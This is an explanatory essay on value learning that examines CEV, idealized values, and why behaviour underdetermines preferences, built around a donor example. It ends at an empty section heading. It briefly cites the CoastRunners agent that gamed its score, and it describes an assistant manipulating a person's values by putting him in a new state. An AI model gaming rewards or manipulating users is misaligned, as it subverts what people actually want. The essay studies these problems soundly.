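# Objections to building AI systems that learn what people would want on reflection

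## What it means to learn what a person would want on reflection

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Engineers build a value learner, a system that estimates what a person or group values from evidence such as choices, ratings or statements, and acts on that estimate. Petersen (2020) gives the usual reason for this approach in *Machines learning values*: human values seem too complex to program by hand. He also raises three philosophical problems. First, it is unclear how a system could learn its final values, since judging one supposedly final value against another seems to need a further standard. Second, it is unclear how to read a system's values off its physical or computational structure. Third, somebody still has to say which values the system should learn.

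Some researchers propose that an AI system should learn what people would value after reflection, with more information and fewer mistakes. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person gives, or would give, to a desire, choice or outcome after careful thought. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not reflectively endorse the craving. Few people think most of their choices through, so these proposals need an idealization procedure, which is a specified change to the person's situation, such as more facts, more time, more arguments or fewer errors. Proponents treat the outcome as showing or determining what the person values. The person's idealized values are the evaluative attitudes they would have at the end of the procedure.

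A procedure for reflection could either show what a person's values are or determine them. If it only shows them, its result can be wrong. If it determines them, the result is right by definition, and what the person values depends on which procedure is chosen.

Suppose a donor gives $1,000 a year to a local theatre, and an AI assistant manages the gift for him. He has never thought carefully about where the money should go. If he did, he might keep giving to the theatre or send the money elsewhere.

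### Six targets for the same 1,000 dollars

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sorted the possible goals of alignment into instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He defined interests as what is objectively good for a person, and values as what the AI agent morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Both bring in a standard in addition to the person's own wants. The other four can be ordered by how far they are from what the person says now. Two more targets, approval after some thought and fully idealized values, complete the order.

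The nearest target is the literal instruction. The donor once typed "send the theatre 1,000 dollars every December", so an assistant following that instruction pays the account on file every December, even after the theatre has gone bankrupt and the money goes to its creditors. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's designers trained it to maximise its score, and it drove in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

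An assistant that tried to do what the donor intended would notice the bankruptcy and either hold the payment and ask, or pay the company that took over the actors. Even this takes a lot of understanding of language, institutions and custom. But it doesn't protect the donor from a bad intention, and Gabriel points out that people have many intentions that are misinformed or harmful.

An assistant that targets revealed preferences ignores what the man says and looks at what he does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) matches this target with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a numerical score over outcomes) from someone's behaviour. If the man's bank records show the yearly gift, no theatre tickets for four years, and twenty dollars to everyone who has ever come to his door with a collecting tin, the assistant might conclude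 that he likes being asked and send the 1,000 dollars to whoever asks next.

The next target is approval after some thought. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described it in *Approval directed agents*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered alignment. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. In his simplest version, the system estimates how the overseer would rate each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he had a few hours to think about it. The hours are hypothetical, so the donor doesn't have to do this thinking himself. The assistant predicts how he would rate each possible payment after an evening with the list, and quite likely the theatre keeps most of its money. Christiano chose a few hours because very long thought might change a person's priorities in ways nobody foresaw.

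With informed preference, the assistant does what the donor would want if he were rational and knew the relevant facts. If he gives because he wants children in the town to see plays, but the theatre spends his gift on the lobby, the assistant would serve the same goal by funding school matinees somewhere else. Gabriel, following Hume, notes that this approach is limited because a fully informed person who reasons well could still have any goal, including a cruel or self-destructive one.

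When values are fully idealized, a person's ends can change too. The procedure now takes into account arguments the donor has never heard, a clear view of his own motives, and his wish to be a somewhat different man. The 1,000 dollars could go to malaria nets, to the theatre after all, or to something he would not now recognise as a cause.

The order of these targets follows a measure that Yudkowsky (2004) calls distance in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Distance is measured from the person's actual decision. A conclusion is at short distance if he would readily agree with it once someone explained it. It is at medium distance if he would need long education and argument before it looked obvious in retrospect, and at long distance if his present self would find it incomprehensible. Redirecting the gift from a bankrupt theatre is a short-distance step, while spending it on malaria nets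 is at least a medium-distance one for a man who loves the stage.

Existing systems stay close to people's current preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that alignment work in practice relies on preferences, often inferred from people's clicks, and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the common method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), it treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike.

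### Why anyone wants the distant ones

The case for going further starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Yudkowsky's first example is a factual error. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A fulfills his request but does not help him. He will wish he had chosen otherwise, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

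Weak will is a different failure, because the person may know every fact. Gabriel mentions addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting, which means weighting near rewards so heavily that one abandons a plan when it is time to act. The donor has a mild version, since he resolves every November to compare some charities but renews his donation each December without doing so.

People are also inconsistent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits those preferences, but there are still sensible ways to help him: offer all three at once and see which he takes, work out which he would enjoy most, or let him choose and check that nothing is poisonous. A helper could also explain that his preferences are circular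 and do what he then asks, using one of the other methods if his answer varies wildly with how this is explained. A donor could have the same problem, ranking the theatre above a food bank, the food bank above a hospice, and the hospice above the theatre.

A person may also have motives he has not examined. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve and sincerely explains that Steve hurts people. Someone who could look inside Fred's mind would see that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The donor may likewise be giving money because he wants his brother-in-law to have to walk past a plaque.

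Some of these examples support idealization better than others. The box of diamonds is persuasive because Fred would immediately agree with the correction, and much of idealization's appeal comes from cases like it. In the case of Steve, somebody has to decide that Fred's stated principle should override his hatred rather than the reverse. The pizza case shows that something has gone wrong, but not which topping is right. A person can also be badly off without feeling any error, and Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's point that people who have had little learn not to want more.

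*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative proxies for those things but poor targets in themselves. One can accept this and still reject idealization. The paper itself calls for richer models of how people decide and a pluralist, contractualist view of living with AI.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

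The fullest proposal for a distant target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what people would largely agree they wanted if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. He does not intend CEV for the first superintelligence anyone builds.

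Arbital illustrates the basic idea with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think he would ask for it if he knew what was in the refrigerator. You have added a fact to your model of his mind and used the model to predict what he would then want.

On this account, a person's mind can change in three ways. The first is by gaining knowledge, as in the lemonade example. The second is by hearing arguments. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might drop it after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization over time. The third is by gaining reflectivity, which means self-knowledge and, to some degree, self-control. Someone who campaigns to ban green shoes out of what he takes for kindness might stop if he saw a printout of his emotions and found mostly bitterness towards the people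 who wear them.

The procedure has to count only valid arguments, judged by conditions the person would endorse, because other things could also change the person's mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of spinning pixel patterns that hack the brain. The article treats extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means for one individual. The theory's closest academic relatives include reflective equilibrium (the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments, associated with Rawls and Goodman) and the ideal advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton.

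In "coherent extrapolated volition", "coherent" refers to agreement among people. The system acts where their extrapolated wishes agree and refrains where they differ. It would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, for example, because nearly everyone would presumably still object to that. It would not act on preferences about pizza, because people would still disagree about them. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's 2004 version, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The system also needs less certainty to prevent something than to impose it. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to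 stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for working out what procedure people would want next. It might replace itself, or shut down if people turned out to want that. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. He added that the problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined.

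CEV probably wouldn't determine what happens to the donor's 1,000 dollars, because Yudkowsky thought it should settle a few background rules and not manage the details of individual lives. A personal assistant would use the same kind of extrapolation for one man, without having to combine his wishes with everybody else's.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Systems also differ in how much of a person's values they try to learn, a distinction Christiano drew in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep acting on them if he died tomorrow. Over months and years, it may pursue quite different goals from the ones he would have chosen. A narrow learner picks up the goals he is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without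 introducing new ones. It may correct errors that he would recognise as errors.

With narrow value learning, an assistant learns that a donor wants his payment sent before the tax year ends and the receipt kept on file. Ambitious value learning could let it manage his giving for a century after his death. *What is narrow value learning?* explains that the second task is much harder because people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has encountered.

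Learning a person's fully idealized values nearly always requires ambitious learning. But Christiano suggested a way that narrower learning could lead to it. A system that understands only a person's short-term aims might still help them avoid mistakes while they deliberate, and their conclusions after long deliberation could then define what they value.

### The argument and its premises

The case for a reflective value learner, one that aims at idealized values, rests on six premises.

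1. The evidence fixes the person's values well enough. From records, ratings and conversation, a learner can tell whether the donor loves the theatre or has merely never cancelled the payment.
2. Some idealization procedure is privileged: one way of adding facts, time and arguments has an authority that rival ways lack. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts this, partly because the result may be indeterminate.
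3. Somebody can detect errors in the estimate. If the assistant reports that the donor would favour malaria nets, there has to be some way to find out that it is wrong.
4. The estimate is affordable, in computation and in human time.
5. Acting on the estimate is legitimate, even where the donor says he disagrees. Yudkowsky himself thought that a human friend should stop extrapolating where the other would no longer readily agree.
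6. Nothing simpler would do. Following the donor's instructions, or seeking his approval, would leave out something that matters.

Together, the six claims support building a system that estimates people's idealized values and acts on them. Each of the main objections is that one of these claims is false.

The premise about detecting errors already causes difficulty within CEV. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build the procedure and are appalled that its output includes no glorious deaths in battle. If they can check the output, they will be tempted to overrule it, which defeats the purpose, but if they don't check, a bug could lead the AI to turn their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to let a single person see the output and answer only "proceed" or "stop". After a "stop", the programmers would get no other information.

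Critics of these systems reject different premises, but they often sound as if they agree because they all oppose building them. Some think the task is impossible in principle. If no fact determines which idealization of the donor is the right one, more computing power will not help. Others think there is an answer but that no one can yet compute or check it with a reasonable amount of resources, an objection that better methods could remove. A third group thinks such systems are not needed yet, because an assistant that pays the right theatre on time and asks when unsure is good enough for now. They could hold this view even if idealized values were well defined and easy to learn. Critics who call the systems paternalistic can accept that the estimate is accurate, easy to obtain and useful, and still object that the money is the donor's.

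Christiano's short essay on Arbital makes three different kinds of claim. He doubts that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many cases, which is an objection in principle. He says it is unclear how to solve the ambitious problem even with unlimited computing power, which is a claim about current knowledge and doesn't mean the problem is impossible. He also argues that narrow learning goes further than it first appears, which bears only on whether ambitious learning is needed. Refuting one of these claims would not refute the other two.

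Whether the claim "not needed yet" holds also depends on what the systems are for. It would be harder to defend for the systems Gabriel describes, which act too fast for anyone to direct them continuously and face situations for which no one has given an instruction or formed an intention.

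## Why behaviour does not settle what a person values

The case for a reflective value learner assumes that the evidence determines a person's values well enough. Most of the evidence about the donor is behaviour, such as the cheques he wrote, the tickets he didn't buy and the appeals he threw away. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong argued that behaviour alone cannot support this assumption, however much of it a learner sees. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, where the usual methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the learner has to infer both what a person wants and how well he pursues it.

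### One cheque, three donors

A policy, π, is a rule that gives a person's action in every situation he could be in. A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what he wants. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything that determines how he acts on what he wants, including good reasoning, false beliefs, biases and weak will. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

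Mindermann and Armstrong make the learner's task as easy as they can by assuming that it is given the person's whole policy and a full account of how the world responds to every action. The learner can then predict everything the person will do, so more observation would add nothing. Its remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So a person's behaviour alone rules out no hypothesis about what he wants. This is a case of underdetermination, where all the available evidence fits several incompatible answers.

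Suppose the donor's policy is to send the theatre $1,000 every December. At least three different men would do that.

| The donor | His reward function | His planner | What he would do without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational man who likes theatre | 1 for paying the theatre, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward | Pay the theatre |
| A perfectly mistaken man who hates it | −1 for paying the theatre, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Anything except pay the theatre |
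| A man of habit who values nothing | 0 for everything | Writes the cheque whatever the rewards are | No action is better than another |

Mindermann and Armstrong call all three pairs degenerate, including the one in which the man is rational. That explanation seems like common sense when the only evidence is one cheque. But if the learner applies it to his whole life, it has to conclude that he wanted everything he ever did, including boarding the wrong train and paying the late fee on his water bill.

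The mistake could be serious. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret on some reward function. For example, suppose the assistant must send the money to either the theatre or a food bank, and the donor's reward is 1 for one of them and −1 for the other. The largest possible regret is 2. If the assistant picks one, it may pick wrongly and have a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 and its regret is 1, whichever charity the donor prefers. No other method can guarantee a regret below 1, and nothing in the donor's behaviour rules out the bad case.

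### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Results of this kind, which computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force once the learner favours simple hypotheses. Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they get by partly by preferring the simple ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact by defining an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. One might expect "he likes the theatre" to be a much simpler account of the cheque than "he hates the theatre and gets every decision exactly backwards".

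It isn't, and the proof is short. Take any planner and reward function that fit the donor's behaviour. A program that outputs the pair needs only one more step to output his policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. Now start from the policy and build the man of habit. His reward function is zero everywhere, and his planner is "return this policy", so he costs a few more characters. The rational man costs a few more too: his reward function checks whether an action matches the policy, and his planner is a loop that looks for the highest number. In symbols, if K is complexity and the policy is π,

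K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(any pair that fits) + a little more.

The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of anybody's behaviour.

A related result starts from the sensible account of the donor, the one his friends would recognise. If we flip the sign of his reward function and give him a planner that first flips it back, his behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few characters. So for any account of what he values, there is another, about equally simple, on which he values the opposite.

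These results do not hold for every programming language. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language, and somebody could design one in which a single character stands for the sensible account of the donor. Mindermann and Armstrong restrict their results to languages that can express the steps above briefly, as ordinary ones can.

They also conjecture, without proof, that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible account has to put numbers on every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need figures like these for every situation. Another reason is that somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Psychologists asked people about the Allais paradox,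 a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of rational choice. The people asked disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is true, a learner that halves its confidence for each extra bit of program will give the sensible account almost no weight. Even if it is false, the sign-flipping result means the learner can't use simplicity to find out whether the donor loves the theatre or hates it.

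Other measures of simplicity do not seem to fix this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the preprint of the same paper, has an appendix on measures that also count running time. These measures would penalise the rational man's planner for calling his reward function once for every possible action, since each call runs the whole policy to check whether the action matches. But a slightly more sophisticated planner can detect that the reward function is only a wrapper around a policy, and run the policy once. Requiring the reward function to be simple does not help either, because no reward function is simpler than zero. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three men in the table, but it would probably let in others who are just as strange, such as a man who is the rational donor on weekdays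 and the man of habit at weekends.

One objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and by the same reasoning a single law with the initial conditions written into it would be about as simple, yet nobody concludes from this that the laws of nature are unknowable. However, both descriptions predict the next eclipse equally well, so the choice between them doesn't matter for that purpose. A value learner depends on the split, because it keeps the reward function and discards the planner.

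### Unlimited data and computing power

Christiano had reached a similar view by a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem and thinks researchers have made very little progress on it.

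The difficulty is that the system is supposed to choose better than the person it learns from. If engineers only want a system to match an expert, they can train it to predict what the expert does, and a more accurate model is a better one. But a perfectly accurate model of the donor would just send the theatre $1,000 every December. Improving on his choices requires a way to separate the actions to keep from the ones to throw out. Only a model of his mistakes can provide that, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Engineers can't use accuracy to choose between error models, because a model of a man who loves the theatre and a model of a man who hates it but donates by mistake can make exactly the same predictions.

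Current models of human error are simple and mostly treat a person as a rational agent with random noise added. Christiano thinks that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so a principled answer to "what is the brain optimising?" would most likely be reproductive success. He allows that cognitive science might produce a better answer, but thinks it more likely that researchers will find that the question was not well defined.

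He makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a crude model of their errors is roughly right. The exception does not cover designing a city.

### Why a reflective learner needs the split

Many assistants can ignore this problem. An assistant that renews the donor's gift every December does the same thing for all three men in the table. If it also reminds the donor about the tax year, it has to make the small assumption that he doesn't want to miss the deadline, and he will complain if that is wrong.

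A reflective learner is supposed to work out what the man would value if he made fewer errors, so it first needs an account of which parts of his conduct are errors. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, removing all his errors means replacing his planner with a perfectly rational one and keeping his reward function. The last column of the table shows that the same cheque can lead to a recommendation to write another cheque, a recommendation to avoid the theatre for life, or no recommendation at all. These differences arise before anyone has chosen between rival procedures for idealizing him.

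The perfectly mistaken donor is implausible, but realistic cases have the same structure. Suppose the donor resolves in November to compare some charities and never does. He may be procrastinating, in which case a system that corrects his errors will do the comparison for him. Or he may dislike treating charity as shopping, in which case the error was the resolution itself, which he made out of passing guilt after reading the newspaper.

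Another appendix to the preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes an agent that can put a person into a state where he pursues a different reward function chosen by the agent. His behaviour afterwards fits both a rational man whose wants depend on his state and a man whose wants never changed but whose behaviour the agent has overridden. Suppose the assistant shows the donor a moving film about malaria, and he sends all his money abroad. Nobody can tell from his behaviour alone whether the film corrected his mistake or manipulated him. A procedure that consists of showing people new facts and arguments would produce such cases all the time.

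### How far a few assumptions go

Mindermann and Armstrong write that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's irrationality every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation. A normative assumption is a premise about which behaviour counts as error and which reflects preference, and it cannot be derived from the behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a learner with a small number of such assumptions could infer the rest from data. Several results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to how much particular assumptions would help.

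Economists have for decades inferred people's preferences from their choices by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the same assumption. Google used this approach to learn what travellers care about in a route, fitting a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This supports the view that a few assumptions are enough to infer preferences, but getting from one place to another is Christiano's own example of an easy case.

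Even the right planner doesn't pin down the reward function completely. Suppose the learner knows that the person is rational apart from a known kind of noise, knows how the world responds to him, and knows how much he discounts the future. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then fixes his reward function only up to a family of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

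where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, β the discount factor and Φ any bounded function of situations. Φ works like a deposit that he pays on entering a situation and gets back when he leaves, so it makes no difference to his choices. While his circumstances stay the same, every member of the family recommends the same actions and the ambiguity is harmless. But if the consequences of his actions change, the deposits no longer cancel, and two reward functions that agreed about everything he has done can disagree about what he should do next. That is awkward for a method whose whole purpose is to ask what he would want in different circumstances.

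A wrong planner, meaning a wrong assumption about how a person's values lead to his actions, is worse, because the learner gets no sign of the error. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take an action the more they value it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under this assumption, any behaviour can be explained by some reward function, provided that the person has at least some chance of taking every action. So the method returns a reward function even if the person isn't noisily rational, and that function need not be his.

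The less we assume about how a person chooses, the less we can infer from his choices about what he values. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone who is still finding out what he likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. In one version they assume only that he improves, so that his average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. A learner that watches him can then find his best option by guessing that it is whatever he chose last, but it cannot learn how much he likes the others. For any method, there is a person for whom its errors persist. If a donor tries several charities and settles on the theatre, the learner can infer that the theatre comes first but not whether the food bank is a close second, which it would need to know if the theatre closed.

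Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by also assuming noisy rationality, so that how often a person chooses an option indicates how strongly he prefers it. If a donor chooses the theatre nine times for every time he chooses the food bank, he values the theatre more by ln 9, or about 2.2, divided by a measure of how consistent his choices are. They prove that if a person's estimates of his own rewards converge on the truth, simple averages of his choices recover the reward function itself. So a modest assumption about how people learn does make it possible to infer values from behaviour, as the reply requires. But both versions assume that the person ends up knowing what is good for him.

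People with confirmation bias may not learn from experience which option suits them best. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates, and who tends to see a failure as a success when he already expects success. They prove that, under certain starting beliefs, such a user has some chance of choosing an inferior option for ever. In their simulations, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds. Similarly, a donor who sees his charity's failures as successes may never learn that another charity would suit him better, and an AI system that assumes his settled choice is his best one will repeat his mistake.

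### Learning a person's biases from data

A learner could also try to discover the biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some agents planned perfectly and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with noisy versions of each. The researchers trained a neural network to model the planner from the agents' behaviour while also inferring the rewards. They then measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

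They knew that this was impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They then tried two methods. The first gave the learner the true rewards for most of the tasks. The second assumed that people are close to rational, and trained the network to plan perfectly before it saw any behaviour. The learner obtained about 90% of the maximum reward on average with the first method and about 85 or 86% with the second. A learner that modelled every agent as noisily rational got 80%, and one that modelled every agent as perfect got 67%.

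Without either starting point, the learner got roughly nothing, between −4 and 3%. Yet in new grids it predicted the actions of perfect agents 72% of the time in one version, compared with 63 or 64% for the learners with a near-rational start. So the learner that predicted best had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. When they replaced the neural network with an exact planner, the learner got 98% of the maximum on perfect agents, compared with about 87% for the learned planners, so the network's imprecision hurt performance more than its flexibility helped. Better networks could close that gap, but they would not help the learner that started with no assumptions. All of the agents were simulated, so the researchers could look up the true rewards, which nobody can do for the donor.

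Researchers sometimes know what a person wants in a particular task. When Shah discussed the paper on the podcast AXRP, its host, Daniel Filan, described experiments that pay people in lottery tickets. If they want to win at all, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one. Rawat and Rust similarly point out that because tennis servers' reward is known, researchers can infer their beliefs from how they serve. A learner could study the donor's biases in settings like these and assume that the same biases apply to his charity. But that is also an assumption, and Shah and colleagues consider it a strong one, because people probably have different biases for different tasks.

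A known bias can even help an observer infer what a person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example in *Human irrationality* in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from his choice which he prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows his preference.

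Learners may not need a perfect account of bias either. Systems that learn from people's ratings usually treat every rating as equally rational. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts that assumption where a rating seems biased, and reports better reward learning even when the detection of bias is imperfect. This gives some support to the idea that biases can be partly learned. The paper also raises the question of what it could mean to recover someone's true preference when it differs from the one they expressed, which a better bias detector would not answer.

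### Asking him, testing him and looking inside

Asking the donor what he values doesn't settle the question, because his answers are behaviour too. He can say things that his bank records don't show, such as that he loves the theatre, that he meant to compare charities, or that he regrets last year's gift. But Christiano's table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations already includes the person's answer to every question anyone could ask, and the perfectly mistaken man would sincerely say that he loves the theatre.

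Speech gives us a good candidate for a normative assumption, namely that we should believe a person who calmly says he made a mistake. This rules out the perfectly mistaken man and the man who values nothing, and it is hard to see why anyone would reject it as a rule of thumb. It does not resolve the realistic cases, because people's accounts of themselves are unsteady. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. In November the donor says he ought to compare charities, and in January he says he is glad he stayed loyal. The rule does not determine which statement corrects the other.

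Besides confirmation bias, Biechy and colleagues consider a simpler bias that doesn't depend on what the person expects. The person sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, so an option that succeeds with probability μ seems to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). Suppose a donor choosing between a theatre and a food bank recognises every good result but mistakes half of the bad ones for good. If the theatre does well 50% of the time and the food bank 80%, they will seem to him to do well 75% and 90% of the time. He will then behave exactly like an unbiased donor in a town where those are the true figures. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody who sees only the choices can do better than chance at telling the two donors apart, and the classifiers they trained on thousands of simulated histories were right 50% of the time. A learner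 could also run tests, rather than only observe choices.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose, at least for an observer who can interfere. In their model, the observer makes the user's chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and carries on. Sixteen rounds were enough to tell the two types apart in most simulated cases, or 27 if the observer had to wait for the user to choose the option himself. Whether passive observation could also detect this bias is an open question.

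This supports the reply that a learner can get more from questions and experiments than from watching. But Biechy and colleagues say that a real user would find sixteen failures in a row intolerable, and that observers should never fabricate outcomes. They also assume that the user wants his option to succeed. A donor who keeps giving to a theatre after sixteen bad seasons may be deceiving himself, or he may be loyal to it however bad it is. The test alone can't distinguish self-deception from this kind of loyalty, which isn't a mistake.

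Another option is to look inside the person. In their preprint, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, he has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob rather than the money, have judged from his manner that he has the better hand, and be calling so that he wins big. These motives are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read the program behind Alice's decision could tell them apart, because the first Alice's program would estimate her chances from the cards and the second's from Bob's behaviour. But the reader would need to know what the parts of the program stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

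### Borrowing human judgment from language models

If people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, a language model trained on their writing has probably absorbed many of them. Someone who asks such a model about a man who sends a cheque to a theatre every year will not hear that he secretly detests it. This largely answers the problem of degenerate explanations, because the learner can take its normative assumptions from people who already hold them, without deriving them from behaviour or having engineers write them down.

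It is less clear how well current models apply these assumptions to an individual. Biechy and colleagues also tried a language model as the observer in their tests. At its best it scored 0.92 on a measure of how well it ranked biased users above unbiased ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was less accurate at labelling users, because it was bad at setting the cutoff between biased and unbiased. Their language-model experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and a larger one might do better. An assistant with the same weakness might correctly detect signs that the donor is procrastinating but be unable to judge whether they are strong enough to act on.

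People also only partly share these assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The differences came from their ideas of what a person is rather than from what they knew. Some readers would call the donor's yearly renewal a failure to think, and others would call it faithfulness. A model that has learned from both groups could report the disagreement accurately, but it would have to take one side to correct the donor's errors.

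## Why a person's values do not settle how to idealize them

Suppose the assistant can infer the donor's values from his behaviour and knows every attitude he now has, including how fond he is of the theatre, what he thinks he owes to strangers, and which of his motives embarrass him. It still has to choose an idealization procedure, because it could give him any number of facts or arguments, in any order, and any amount of time to think.

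In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith doubts that any one idealization procedure has an authority the others lack. He examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that the outcome of such a procedure determines what is valuable for a person rather than just revealing it. This had been roughly his own best guess about what values are, so he is not a hostile critic.

### Nothing to hold fixed

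Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a slot in its program. The programmers can make Clippy far more knowledgeable and intelligent, then check the slot to make sure its values haven't changed. But they don't need to idealize Clippy to find out what it values, because they can read the slot.

He assumes that people have no separate slot for values, though he allows that somebody might dispute this. Their beliefs, wants, habits of thought and ways of deciding are tangled together. If he is right, an engineer can't tell the assistant to improve the donor's knowledge and leave the donor's values alone, because the two aren't separate. In terms of planners and reward functions, the donor has no reward function until some procedure makes one out of the tangle, so the procedure helps to determine what the donor values.

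Some corrections avoid this difficulty. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Alfred has a clear goal and a false belief about how to reach it. But of the eight cases Carlsmith lists in which people seem to be wrong about what to value, Alfred's is basically the only one this simple. Denny, for example, knows that $10,000 would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. Since Denny already knows the relevant facts, to call the piano a mistake we have to decide that the choice he would make while picturing the lives should overrule the one he would make in his ordinary state of mind, and he could presumably picture the piano vividly too.

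A procedure also has to specify which of the idealized person's attitudes to use. Carlsmith notes that some versions of the view use judgments and others use desires, intentions or plans. After a year of thought, the donor might judge that malaria nets are best and still want to support the theatre.

### A galaxy-sized self and a dangerous novel

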